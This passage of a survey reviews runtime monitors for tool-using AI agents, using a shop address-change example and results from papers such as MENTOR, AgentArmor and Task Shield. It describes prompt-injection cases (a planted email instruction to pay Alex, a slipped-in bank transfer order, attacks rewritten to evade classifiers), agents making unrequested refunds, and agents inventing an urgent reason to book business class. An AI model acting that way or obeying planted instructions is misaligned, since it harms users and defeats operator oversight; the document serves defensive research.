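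On 2,508 calls that the researchers labelled by hand, 94% of StateMirror's flags were correct, and it found 72% of the faulty calls. A version that flagged every assumption without looking at the workspace found 98% of the faulty calls, but only 58% of its flags were correct. StateMirror's lookups took a median of 1.5 milliseconds, whereas three judge models took about 15 to 18 seconds and were less accurate overall. On runs that ended in success, StateMirror found only 53% of the faulty calls. Many of the ones it missed in these runs involved conditions that arise only while the code is running.

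For the live test, Shan and colleagues began with 475 runs of a bug-fixing agent in which StateMirror only logged its warnings. In 79 of them, it flagged a call that it would have blocked. The researchers replayed those 79 runs up to the flagged call, then had StateMirror block it and tell the agent what was wrong. In 73 cases, the agent's first replacement no longer had the fault. The table gives averages per run, with text measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes:

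| 79 runs with a flagged call | Logging only | Blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 48 | 48 |
| Time | 739 seconds | 623 seconds |
| Tokens | 805,000 | 710,000 |

Blocking the calls saved 15.8% of the time and 11.8% of the tokens in runs with a flagged call, but the agent solved no more tasks. This may be because a command that refers to a missing file soon produces an error message, which gives the agent much the same information. If the other 396 runs used about as much time and as many tokens on average, the saving across all 475 would be roughly 2 to 3%. The test covered only Python bug-fixing with one model, Qwen3.8.

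The method could be more useful to the shop, where a mistaken call may succeed instead of producing an error. Changing the address on order 4417 only helps if the parcel is still in the warehouse. If the database accepts a new address after dispatch, the agent will report success even though the parcel is going to the old one. A monitor could check the shipping status first and block the call if the parcel has shipped.

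### Why a well-formed wrong call looks normal

Now suppose the agent writes 4471 instead of 4417. The tool is on the permitted list, the order number has four digits, and the tool's code has the same effects as always. Order 4471 also exists and hasn't left the warehouse. The database accepts the change, the tool result confirms it, and another customer's parcel goes to 12 Mill Lane.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how much such errors raise the rate of task failure. The agents worked with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. After an agent wrote its first call, the harness replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester for London, and ran the call. The agents failed 52.4% of the tasks without the substitution and 74.5% of the same tasks with it. Among runs where at least one call ran and none broke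 its schema, the failure rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The agents could have noticed that a result was about the wrong city, for example, but they rarely repeated the call with the right value.

Gurram also tested a monitor that takes a median of seven microseconds per run. It stops a run at the second failed call, or if the final answer contains a number that no tool returned. The check for failed calls fired in 3.2% of 374 runs where a valid but wrong argument was substituted, compared with 3.5% of the same tasks without the substitution. The check couldn't distinguish the two groups because a call with a valid but wrong argument runs normally.

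The monitor wasn't much better at finding wrong answers in general. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, it stopped 186 runs on tasks whose answers Gurram could verify. Without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those tasks wrong. Stopping 186 runs at random would have caught 130 wrong answers on average. Chance variation between runs may explain some of the gap, but there is no sign that the monitor was picking out the wrong answers.

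These results come from one simple monitor and older models. The monitor never compared a call's arguments with the request, so its failure isn't evidence against rules that do compare them. It does suggest that watching for errors is a poor substitute for that comparison. There may also be fewer errors to catch than the main tests showed, because the agents in those tests couldn't see the tools' schemas. When Gurram made the schemas visible, malformed calls largely disappeared.

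Gurram suggests comparing a call's arguments with the request. In a replay of the recorded runs, this comparison separated the altered runs from the clean ones. But the runs had been altered by replacing correct values with wrong ones, so the test's design partly guaranteed this result. Gurram presents the comparison only as a direction for further work.

In the shop example, this comparison would catch the wrong order number, 4471, because the request contains the right one. Checking a customer number that the agent had taken from the order record would be harder, because the monitor would also have to track what earlier calls returned. The comparison wouldn't catch the refund for the late parcel, because that call has the right order number.

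## Checks on the order of calls and the flow of data

Some calls are right or wrong depending on what came before them. In the shop, `update_address` on order 4417 is correct once the agent has looked up the order and found that the parcel is still in the warehouse. Before the lookup it is a mistake, because the parcel may already be on a van. The call has the same name and arguments in both cases, so a monitor that checks only the call can't distinguish them.

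*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses business travel as its example. An agent has to arrange a trip from Toronto to Chicago, and the company's manual requires a distance check before any booking. The agent tries to book a train at step one and a flight at step two, both too early. At step three it checks the distance, which is 700 km. By step five a flight booking is allowed.

### Writing a procedure in temporal logic

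MENTOR, the monitor that Anand and colleagues built, works from a translation of the manual into linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for stating what must or must not happen over a sequence of steps. LTL takes "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) from ordinary logic and adds operators that refer to time. MENTOR's rules mostly need four of them:

| Operator | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| G p | globally | p is true at this step and every later one |
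| F p | eventually | p is true at this step or some later one |
| p W q | weak until | p stays true until q happens, or to the end if q never happens |
| O p | once | p is true now or was true earlier |

The rule that no booking may come before a distance check is:

```
¬(booked_train(x, y) ∨ booked_flight(x, y))  W  checked_distance(x, y)
```

Under this rule, the agent may not book a train or a flight from x to y until it has checked the distance from x to y. MENTOR applies the rule to each route separately, so checking Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. The same rule can also be written in terms of past events, as G(booked → O checked), which means that a check must come before every booking.

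A rule can also depend on a tool's result. The manual bans flights under 500 km, which becomes the formula G(distance_small(x, y) → G ¬booked_flight(x, y)). Once a check returns a short distance, the agent must not book a flight on that route for the rest of the run.

An agent that checked the distance and then stopped would obey all these rules without arranging the trip. The specification therefore also requires a booking to succeed eventually:

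```
F( booked_train_ok(x, y) ∨ booked_flight_ok(x, y) )
```

The ending "ok" means that the tool's result confirmed the booking, so a failed attempt doesn't count. Anand and colleagues call a booking an open duty until it succeeds.

### Rules for the address task

Suppose the shop's written procedure tells staff to look up an order before changing its address, to leave the address alone once the parcel has shipped, and to tell the customer about every change. For an order number n, the rules might be:

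```
A   ¬changed(n)  W  looked_up(n)
B   G( shipped(n) → G ¬changed(n) )
C   G( changed_ok(n) → F told(n) )
D   F( changed_ok(4417) ∨ shipped(4417) )
```

Here `changed` is true when the agent calls `update_address`, and `changed_ok` is true when the result confirms the change. `shipped` is true when `get_order` returns a shipped status, and `told` is true when a message to the customer goes out. The first three rules come from the procedure and would apply to every order. Rule D comes from the support worker's request.

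The second half of rule D is easy to forget. Without it, an agent that found the parcel already gone would have no permitted way to finish, because B would forbid the change while D still required it. Anand and colleagues point out that a failed call doesn't cancel a duty, so a specification has to state such exceptions explicitly.

### From rules to a verdict on each call

These formulas apply to complete runs, but a monitor has to check a run before it ends. MENTOR converts the formulas into a game on a finite graph, played by the agent and its environment. The agent's moves are its tool calls. The results are the environment's moves because the agent can't control them. For example, a lookup may show that the parcel has shipped, or a booking may fail.

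Each position in the game records only what the rules still require. A call that breaks a rule leads to a position from which no compliant run is possible. Finishing counts as success only if no requirements remain.

An algorithm then marks two sets of calls at each of the agent's positions. Unsafe calls break a rule immediately or make a later breach unavoidable. Progressing calls bring an open duty closer to completion. For the shop, the main positions would be:

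| What has happened so far | Unsafe | Progressing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `update_address`, finishing | `get_order` |
| The lookup shows the parcel in the warehouse | finishing | `update_address` |
| The address has changed | finishing | `send_message` |
| The customer knows about the change | none | finishing |
| The lookup shows that the parcel has shipped | `update_address` | finishing |

MENTOR blocks the unsafe calls and uses the progressing ones to suggest a next step. The agent can make any other call, such as a second `get_order`. If duties are still open after a set number of calls (25 in the main tests), MENTOR lets the agent finish anyway.

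The refund for the late parcel would pass all four rules, because none of them mentions refunds. The travel example suggests a remedy. The manual allows business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and the route has no economy seats left. Unmonitored agents often invented an urgent reason after the booking tool rejected their first attempt. To avoid relying on the agent's claim, MENTOR has a separate language model, the labeller, convert the user's request into a structured record before the first call. In this case the record includes `urgent=false`. The shop could record `refund_requested=false` in the same way and forbid refunds whenever it applies. That would stop the refund, provided somebody had thought of refunds when writing the procedure.

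### Checking the arguments with a solver

The business-class restriction concerns an argument, and arguments can be any text or number. The LTL formulas deal only with statements that are true or false at a given step, so MENTOR keeps a separate set of constraints for arguments:

```
class = business  →  business_allowed(history, x, y)
```

MENTOR checks the agent's proposed call against the constraint. If the call fails, MENTOR passes the constraint to Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. For the Chicago trip, Z3 can keep the route and change the class to economy. In the shop, if a constraint fixed the order number, Z3 could correct a mistaken 4471 to 4417.

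Constraints can also refer to earlier results. The shop could require the customer number in `send_message` to be one that `get_order` returned for order 4417.

Checking only the order of calls, and not their arguments, can miss many errors. Anand and colleagues examined SOP-Bench, a published test set in which one task is to look up a patient's details, such as their insurance status, and then register the patient with those details. The test set's scoring program doesn't read the arguments. In 68% of the runs it counted as successful for an unmonitored Qwen3 agent, and 48% for Llama 3.1, the registration didn't match what the agent had looked up.

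### What the translation does not guarantee

Language models also translate the manual into formulas. One model writes the formulas, and another writes sample runs and labels each as compliant or not. An ordinary program compares the formulas' results with the labels and sends any disagreements back to the first model, which can revise a formula or dispute a label. A third model consults the manual to settle any remaining disagreements. The process ends when the formulas and labels agree, or after a fixed number of rounds.

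Agreement is some evidence that the formulas match the manual, but Anand and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove the formulas capture every requirement correctly. The sample runs cover only the cases that a model generated. Both models also work from the same text, so they may misinterpret it in the same way. Suppose the shop's procedure includes the instruction "tell the customer about every address change". Rule C requires a message after the change. If the shop meant that the customer should be told before the change and have a chance to object, MENTOR would enforce the wrong order even with no error in its logic.

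The labeller can also make mistakes during a run. If it takes "left depot 09:40" to mean that the parcel hasn't shipped, rule B will let the change through. This seems to be a serious weakness with weaker models. In one group of tasks, agents rarely succeeded in all three attempts when an open-weight model without special training did the labelling, whereas they usually did when GPT-4.1 was the labeller. MENTOR also can't guarantee that the agent's messages to people are correct. Rule C is satisfied once a message goes out, even if it gives the customer the wrong address.

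### Rules written by hand

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language in which people can write rules themselves. Each rule names an event, the conditions to check and what to do if they hold. A rule for the shop's refunds might be:

```
rule @inspect_refund
trigger   issue_refund
check     !refund_requested
enforce   user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so under this rule a person must approve any refund that nobody requested. Other rules can stop the run, carry out a prescribed action instead, or have the model reconsider. Each condition is a short function in ordinary code that takes the request and the record so far.

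A rule can depend on earlier steps. In one test, a simulated household robot planned to find a mug, fill it with water, find a laptop and pour. The same plan with a houseplant instead of the laptop would have been harmless. An AgentSpec rule stopped the robot at the last step because the laptop wasn't on a list of things that may get wet.

AgentSpec could express rule A by checking for a lookup whenever the agent calls `update_address`, and could enforce rule C by checking for a message when the agent tries to finish. But someone has to write and maintain the code for each condition, and AgentSpec doesn't work out in advance which calls would lead to a dead end.

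Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it wrote a program for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. Another 58 came from two categories where the agent's code did not contain the fault in question. Excluding those, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, about one in six. They had also written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the detection rate is probably higher than it would be for risks that nobody had described.

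In the household tests, the rules prevented every dangerous task, while the success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Rules written by a language model, OpenAI's o1, prevented law-breaking in five of eight driving scenarios, while rules written by people prevented it in all eight.

Anand and colleagues also tested AgentSpec on a task where the user asked for business class without an urgent reason. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, and in five runs the agent never booked a flight because it had not been told that economy was allowed. They had produced the AgentSpec rules with their own translation process. Besides blocking a call, AgentSpec can prescribe an action or make the model reconsider, so different rules might have prevented some of the failures to book.

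### Tracing where a call came from

Temporal rules control when an agent may make a call. A monitor can also check why the agent is making the call by tracing it back to the text that prompted it. *AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this by treating the trajectory as a program. Its monitor, also called AgentArmor, is meant to stop planted instructions from hijacking the agent, but the method can also catch some drift.

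AgentArmor first turns the trajectory into a graph whose nodes are the standing instructions, the user's request, and each tool name, argument and tool result. It links the nodes in the order they occurred and then adds two kinds of dependency. A control dependency points to a tool's name from the text that led the agent to choose that tool, and a data dependency points to an argument from the text that supplied it. A register of tools adds effects that the trajectory doesn't show, such as the folder that appears when an agent copies a code project.

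Each node then receives a security type made up of an integrity rating and a confidentiality rating, each low, medium or high. Integrity is how far the system trusts the content, and confidentiality is how secret it is. The standing instructions and the user's request start with high integrity, and text from outside, such as an email, starts with low integrity. The ratings then spread along the links. A node with several sources takes the lowest integrity and the highest confidentiality among them.

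In the paper's worked example, a user asks an email agent to search for emails from Alex. AgentArmor allows the search because the user's request prompted both the choice of tool and the name. One of the emails contains an instruction to pay Alex 10 dollars, and the agent proposes a call to `create_trans` to make the payment. A rule bars email agents from using the payment tool if any argument has medium or low integrity. The recipient and the amount came from the email, so AgentArmor blocks the call.

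A monitor that only checked whether the recipient's name appeared in the user's request would have missed the problem, because the user had also mentioned Alex. AgentArmor caught it because it recorded that this "Alex" came from the email.

Nobody attacks the shop in the case of the late parcel, but the refund has a similar origin. If the shop rated order records as low in integrity, the calls would look like this:

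| Call | What prompted it | Where its arguments came from | Lowest integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | The request | The request | High |
| `update_address` | The request | The request | High |
| `issue_refund` | The order record | The order record | Low |
| `send_message` | The shop's instructions | The order record (customer number) | Low |

Requiring high integrity for every argument would stop the refund, but also the message, so the shop would need a stricter rule for refunds than for messages. Even then, the refund rule could block a legitimate request from the support worker, such as "refund the delivery charge if the parcel is late", because the amount would still come from the order record.

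AgentArmor prevents leaks by blocking information from passing to a destination with a lower confidentiality rating. For example, it could stop the agent from posting a customer's phone number on a public page.

AgentArmor's main weakness is how it identifies dependencies. The record shows that the refund came after the lookup, but not that the lookup caused it. AgentArmor therefore has a language model infer what led to each call from the earlier text and the agent's stated reasoning. The type check follows fixed rules, but it can give the wrong answer if the inferred links are wrong. The researchers acknowledge that such mistakes can let attacks through.

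### How well AgentArmor works

On AgentDojo, AgentArmor stopped most attacks and cost little in completed tasks. The researchers compared it with Progent, which writes a policy for each task, and CaMeL, which has a model write a program for the task and controls how data moves through it:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 73% |
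| AgentArmor | 3% | 72% |
| Progent | 2% | 64% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 48% |

AgentArmor's false-alarm rate, measured on runs where the agent hadn't carried out the planted instruction, depended on the model. With GPT-4o, AgentArmor wrongly stopped 2% of these runs on average, and no more than 4% for any of nine types of attack. With GPT-4o mini, the average was 8%, and the rate reached 19% for one type of attack.

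AgentArmor was much worse at detecting attacks when the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a document. In one case, the user asked the agent to read a file of notices from a landlord and do exactly what it said. AgentArmor trusts such a file by default, and with GPT-4o it caught only 40% of the successful attacks of the type that exploited this. A stricter setting caught more attacks but blocked more legitimate tasks. No setting based only on where an instruction came from can solve this, because the legitimate and planted instructions are in the same file.

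Tracing is also slow. AgentArmor took 20.9 seconds to run, with about 70% of that time spent building the graph and 1.1 seconds spent on the type system. *AgentSentry* (2026), which presents a competing monitor, reported that attacked runs took an average of 26 seconds with no defence and 56 seconds with AgentArmor, and that the number of model calls rose from 4.5 to 11.7. *AgentTracer* (2026), which also presents a rival system, used AgentArmor to reconstruct 100 attacks after the fact. AgentArmor recovered more of each attack's path than AgentTracer did, but it included many more unrelated calls. In the shop example, it could trace the refund to an unrelated result.

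Some departures from the task become visible only over several steps. AgentSentry reruns the agent's next step with suspicious parts of the tool results removed, to find out whether they influenced the call. In one group of tests, planted instructions made the agent read material it didn't need and add it to a message that still went to the right person. In the shop, this would be a message to the right customer that included details from other people's orders. Of the 48 attacks, 43 succeeded without a component that looked for trends across neighbouring steps, and 7 succeeded with it.

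### Comparing a run with normal ones

Written rules and security types both require a person or a model to decide in advance what is allowed. A monitor can instead learn what successful runs usually look like and flag any run that differs. In the shop, most runs that correct an address would call `get_order`, `update_address` and `send_message`, in that order. The monitor would flag a run that also called `issue_refund`, even if nobody had written a rule about refunds.

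Datadog, a monitoring software company, describes such a monitor in a talk abstract for its own conference. The talk covers 656 runs of Claude Sonnet, Opus and Haiku. The monitor compared only the number, order and variety of tool calls with a baseline of clean runs, and had no access to the model's reasoning. On well-defined tasks its precision was 100%, meaning that every run it flagged had gone wrong. It failed on vague tasks. Thirty percent of the runs that had gone wrong looked completely normal until Datadog compared their outputs.

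This is a vendor's own account, and the abstract doesn't explain how Datadog decided that a run had gone wrong or how many of the 656 runs had well-defined tasks. A check with perfect precision can also miss many bad runs. Still, the pattern is plausible. If the agent changes the address on order 4471 instead of 4417, it makes the same three calls in the same order, and only the changed record shows the mistake. If the support worker writes "sort out order 4417", good runs will differ so much that there is hardly a normal pattern to compare with.

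*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) checks the order of an agent's tool calls and whether their contents fit together. Its monitor learns from past runs which tools come before which, and which can swap places. In one example, an agent at a clinic looks up a patient's symptoms, analyses them and then refers the patient to a department. A referral before the lookup fails the check on order. But referring a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes, because the agent has often made the same calls in the same order for other patients. To catch such errors, the monitor also learns conditions that link the contents of the calls, such as which symptoms belong to which department.

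The researchers tested TraceAegis on two invented workplaces, each with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. It scored 0.93 and 0.96 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision with the share of abnormal runs found. Both workplaces had fairly fixed procedures, which suits the method. TraceAegis also never discards a pattern it has learned, so if the runs it learned from included drift, it would keep classing that drift as normal however many clean runs came later.

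An academic study found the shape of a run to be a much weaker signal than Datadog's abstract suggests. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 660 runs on tau-bench, of which 596 failed. They measured how often each signal ranked a failed run above a successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

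| Signal | All runs | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

Agents in the airline tasks tended to work longer before giving up, so a long transcript suggested failure. In the shop tasks, failed runs were slightly shorter than successful ones. A monitor tuned on the airline tasks would therefore have done worse than guessing on the shop tasks. A signal based on the model's internal activity just before each step reached 0.79 across both settings together, but few companies can see that activity in the models they use.

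These runs failed at their tasks, but they didn't necessarily drift from them. Naagarajan and Streif could identify a step that made the goal unreachable in only 66 of the 596 runs. In the rest, the agent stopped too early, which barely changes the shape of a run. A temporal rule is better suited to this fault. If the shop's agent changes the address and tries to finish without telling the customer, the run is only one call shorter than usual, but rule C is still open, so the monitor can refuse to let the agent finish.

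Short tasks are also hard to check. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a detector that starts scoring only at the twentieth event in a session. AgentDojo's runs of three to five calls were too short for it, so the researchers joined 20 to 30 tasks into sessions of about 51 calls. The detector was active for 61% of events in these sessions, but for only 10% in sessions of about 20 calls. An address correction takes three or four calls, so a detector like this could not score anything until the agent had handled several customers in one session.

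## Judging whether a call serves the task

The refund for the late parcel is wrong because the support worker never asked for it. If she had written "refund the delivery charge on order 4417", the identical call would be right. The shop can write a rule that forbids unrequested refunds, but something still has to read her message and decide whether it requests one. People phrase requests in too many ways for anyone to list in advance which calls each phrasing justifies.

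El Helou, Ryder and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Inspection and Task-Based Access Control in Zero-Trust Agentic AI*, illustrate the gap with an invented banking example. A user asks an agent for an account balance, but a malicious application slips a line into the model's standing instructions, telling it to transfer 100 to another account first. The model calls the transfer tool, and the transfer passes all five fixed checks, which confirm that the tool descriptions are genuine, that the model requested a call, that the tool's name and its arguments match that request, and that the results are unaltered.

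Wrong calls can also pass fixed rules when there is no attacker. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a monitor that turns a company's written policy into yes/no questions about each call. Of 260 sampled calls that would change an airline's records, 101 were wrong, and 42 of those passed every question. The paper attributes this to the questions, which cover the airline's policy but not what the user asked for.

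### Scoring a call's contribution

*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a monitor should look for actions that don't serve the user's task, whether or not they seem harmful. The paper's monitor, Task Shield, works in three stages.

In the first, a language model reads the user's messages and extracts every instruction, including those implied or nested inside others. It also rewrites questions as instructions, so "where is the parcel?" would become "find the location of the parcel".

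In the second, the model scores each proposed tool call against each instruction, from 0 to 1. A call that carries out the instruction scores 1, and a reasonable intermediate step scores lower. In the paper's examples, checking which rooms are free scores high for "book a meeting room". Searching recent files gets a medium score for "share the project budget", because the file might not be there. A call scores 0 if it is clearly unnecessary or if its arguments don't fit, such as an email to Bob when the user wanted one to Alice.

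In the third, Task Shield adds up the scores. If the total is zero, the harness doesn't run the call, and the agent receives feedback that identifies the problem, warns of the risk and repeats the user's instructions. The agent can then try again. Task Shield checks tool results in a similar way. If a result contains an instruction that serves none of the user's goals, the agent receives the result with a warning attached.

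For the address task, the scores might look like this:

| Call | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order` on 4417 | Between 0 and 1 | The agent needs the record to make the change |
| `update_address` on 4417 | 1 | The request asks for it |
| `update_address` on 4471 | 0 | The order number contradicts the request |
| `issue_refund` on 4417 | 0 | It does nothing for the address |
| `send_message` to the customer | 0 or slightly more | The request doesn't mention it |

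Only a total of zero stops a call, so a small scoring error can let a stray call through. If the judge model gives the refund 0.1 because it would please a customer whose parcel is late, the refund goes through. A stray call also has more chances to score above zero when the request contains many instructions. The check might also wrongly stop the message to the customer. The shop's procedure requires that message, but Jia and colleagues tested calls only against the user's instructions, not a company's standing ones. They note that an agent with a fixed job would have to serve both kinds of instruction.

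### How Task Shield performed

Jia and colleagues ran Task Shield on AgentDojo with models that are now old, using the same model as agent and judge. The table shows their results for the strongest of three types of attack, with one run per task:

| Model | Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 48% | 50% | 69% |
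| GPT-4o | Task Shield | 2% | 70% | 73% |
| GPT-4o mini | None | 27% | 50% | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | Task Shield | 2% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | None | 8% | 35% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Task Shield | 1% | 30% | 35% |

Task Shield reduced successful attacks with all three models, but GPT-3.5 Turbo completed fewer tasks under attack with it than without it. The completion rates under attack call for some caution because, as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out, some of AgentDojo's planted instructions overwrite information that the task requires. In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attack has replaced the bill's contents, so no monitor could enable the agent to complete the task.

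*AgentSentry* retested Task Shield in 2026. Attacks succeeded in 5 to 7% of cases on average, depending on the model, so the protection largely held up. False alarms were a bigger problem, occurring in 23% of attack-free runs with GPT-4o, 12% with Qwen3-Max and 10% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers were presenting a rival monitor, so they had a reason to show Task Shield's weaknesses. Their figures are still the better guide to false alarms, because Jia and colleagues didn't report a rate.

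Both tests probably understate what a determined attacker could do. *AutoDojo* (2026) rewrites planted instructions to get past the defence in use. A classifier called PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini, but 28% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that attacks adapted to Task Shield might get past its judge.

### Measuring distance in meaning

Another approach uses less compute by replacing most of the judge's work with arithmetic. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *AgentTether* makes one list from the task and any guidance the agent is following, and another from the agent's latest action. It then scores how different the two lists are, with a higher score meaning the action is further from the task. The alarm threshold is 0.35 for destructive actions, 0.55 for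 gathering information and 0.50 for everything else.

When a tool returns its result, AgentTether folds the latest score into a moving average:

```
new average = 0.3 × latest score + 0.7 × previous average
```

Take two invented runs in which the average starts at the first score and the default threshold applies throughout:

| Step | First run: score | First run: average | Second run: score | Second run: average |
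|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.435 | 0.8 | 0.555 |

In the first run, the agent makes one odd call, perhaps opening the customer's old orders, and then returns to the address. The average stays below the 0.50 threshold, so there is no alarm. In the second run, the agent makes another odd call, and the average passes the threshold.

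Smoothing prevents one exploratory step from raising an alarm, but it can also hide one serious mistake. If the agent makes three calls that score 0.3 and then a refund that scores 0.8, the smoothed average reaches only 0.45. That is enough to raise an alarm at the lower threshold for destructive calls, but not at the default threshold. The lower threshold can also cause false alarms. If changing an address counted as destructive, the third step of the first run would raise an alarm at 0.435, even though the agent had returned to its task.

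For high-risk cases, AgentTether uses a judge model to confirm the drift before intervening. But the averaged check happens after the tool has run, so a correct alarm about the refund would come after the shop had paid it.

Embeddings measure whether two texts are about similar things, not whether one serves the other. "Refund order 4417" and "correct the address on order 4417" have a lot in common, and changing 4417 to 4471 barely alters the text. A similarity score is therefore probably better for detecting when an agent has moved to a different subject than for catching a wrong action or a wrong order number.

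### Matching tools to a task

Companies usually give software fixed permissions, so an agent allowed to issue refunds can do so during any task. El Helou and colleagues instead propose task-based access control, which grants access to a tool only when the current task requires it.

Their system decides with two calls to a language model. The first reads the conversation up to the tool call and writes a short summary of what the user wants. The second runs on the server that grants permissions. It receives only this summary and the tool's name and description, and answers yes or no.

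The split keeps the customer's conversation off the permissions server and reduces the computation needed for the second step. However, a mistake in the first step carries over into the second. If the description leaves out one of the user's requests, the server may block a tool that the agent needs. The second step also doesn't receive the call's arguments, so it would allow `update_address` on order 4471.

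To test the method, El Helou and colleagues generated conversations from pairs of tasks and tools, drawn from 12 business tool servers. Some conversations contain deliberate distractions. In one, the user wants to remove a mistaken link between two records in an issue tracker and mentions in passing the number of an unrelated wiki page. The irrelevant call fetches the comments on that page. Its argument, the page number, came from the user, so a check that only traced the argument's source would not flag the call.

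In another set, language models played the user, the assistant and the tools. For the irrelevant calls, the assistant had secret orders to use a particular tool while appearing to help. The results below are for this set, which was the hardest:

| Judge model | Irrelevant calls allowed, one user message | Irrelevant calls allowed, longer conversation | Relevant calls blocked, one user message | Relevant calls blocked, longer conversation |
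|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 15% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 13% | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 20% | 2% | 2% |

All four judges let through more irrelevant calls in longer conversations, where they had to work out the task from several messages. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient there, so a larger model isn't necessarily a stricter judge. El Helou and colleagues conclude that such checks aren't yet enough by themselves for long, high-stakes tasks.

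Real tasks could be harder still, because each test conversation involved only one tool. The researchers point out that a tool may look irrelevant on its own but be a necessary step towards using a relevant one. A judge that saw only `get_order` and a request to change an address would have to work out that the agent needs to look up the order before changing the address.

### Reviewers that send the call back

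In *Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026), a second model reviewed each call that the agent, GPT-4o, proposed before the call ran. If the reviewer found a mistake, its comment went into the agent's context and the agent tried again, for up to two or five rounds depending on the test.

Some of their tests came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public test set. In one part, none of the available tools suits the request, so the agent should make no call. An equivalent in the shop would be a request to change a customer's password. GPT-4o got 84.9% of these cases right on its own and 90.4% with GPT-5 mini as the reviewer.

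When GPT-4o reviewed its own calls, its average success rate on tau²-bench rose from 48.7% to 55.8%. The whole gain came from the telephone company tasks, where success rose from 41.2% to 64.0%, while success on the airline and shop tasks fell slightly.

The first version of the reviewer often rejected a correct call as incomplete because it had no result, even though the call hadn't run yet. This caused needless rounds of review in 23% of cases. Explicitly telling the reviewer that a tool call can stand alone reduced the figure to 8%.

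Ta and colleagues also report that their best reviewer, o3-mini, corrected 36.8% of the agent's errors and spoiled 11.7% of its correct responses. These can't be shares of all its errors and all its correct responses, because the agent, GPT-4o, was already right about 91% of the time without a reviewer when a suitable tool existed. At those rates, its score would have gained about 3 points and lost about 11, but it rose slightly, to 91.8%. The rates are more useful for comparing reviewers. With the same instructions, GPT-4o as the reviewer corrected slightly fewer errors (34.9%) and spoiled slightly more correct responses (12.9%).

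### JevAct and its decision model

JevAct uses a decision model called Kev, which takes a question with a fixed set of possible answers and returns a probability for each one without writing any text. It runs only when the agent is about to change a record, transfer the user to a person, or give up.

Claude Opus 4.6 first turns the company's policy into questions and code. For a cancelled booking, Kev judges whether the user asked to cancel or only enquired, while the code calculates the hours since the booking. An answer counts against the call only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. If the call fails, the agent receives an explanation and can revise the call. After two failures, the harness runs the next proposal unchecked, so the agent could still issue the refund on its third attempt.

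*Think Before You Act* tested eleven agents, though not all of them on every test set. The table shows how many became more or less likely to solve a task in all three attempts:

| Test | Agents tested | Improved | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone company (tau²-bench) | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Airline (tau²-bench) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| BFCL, longer conversations | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The gains were largest on the telephone company tasks, at 16.9 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 39.5% to 80.7%, and the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 from 74.6% to 82.5%. The main failure in these tasks is giving up too early, and JevAct has a checklist for that. This may also be why the gain in *Reinforced Agent* came from the telephone company tasks. So neither gain is good evidence that the monitors can recognise an irrelevant call. JevAct's gain also disappeared when a different language model played the customer.

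The airline tasks are closer to the shop's problem, because the agent has to decide which bookings to change. In a single run of the 50 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 50% alone, 57% with only Kev's questions, 68% with only the code checks and 72% with both. Sending every change back once, right or wrong, left success at 50%. The benefit therefore seems to have come mostly from facts that code could look up, and less from judgement.

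### Cost, delay and false alarms

The five methods differ in how much work they do and how often they object to harmless actions:

| Method | Work for each check | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | A judge model extracts instructions and scores the call | 10 to 23% of attack-free runs |
| AgentTether's score | Arithmetic, plus a judge model for high-risk cases | Legitimate exploration can look like drift, especially in airline tasks |
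| Task-based access control | Two calls to a judge model | 1 to 7% of relevant calls in longer conversations |
| Reinforced Agent | One or more reviews | Needless rounds in 8 to 23% of cases |
| JevAct | Code and a decision model, at selected points only | 2 of 159 correct calls, from Kev's questions alone |

These figures measure different things, so the comparison is rough. JevAct has the lowest false-alarm rate, but it misses many wrong calls. In the sample of 260 calls, Kev's questions caught only 32 of the 101 wrong ones. An operator could catch more by raising the 5% threshold, but that would probably cause more false alarms, which can themselves make an agent fail.

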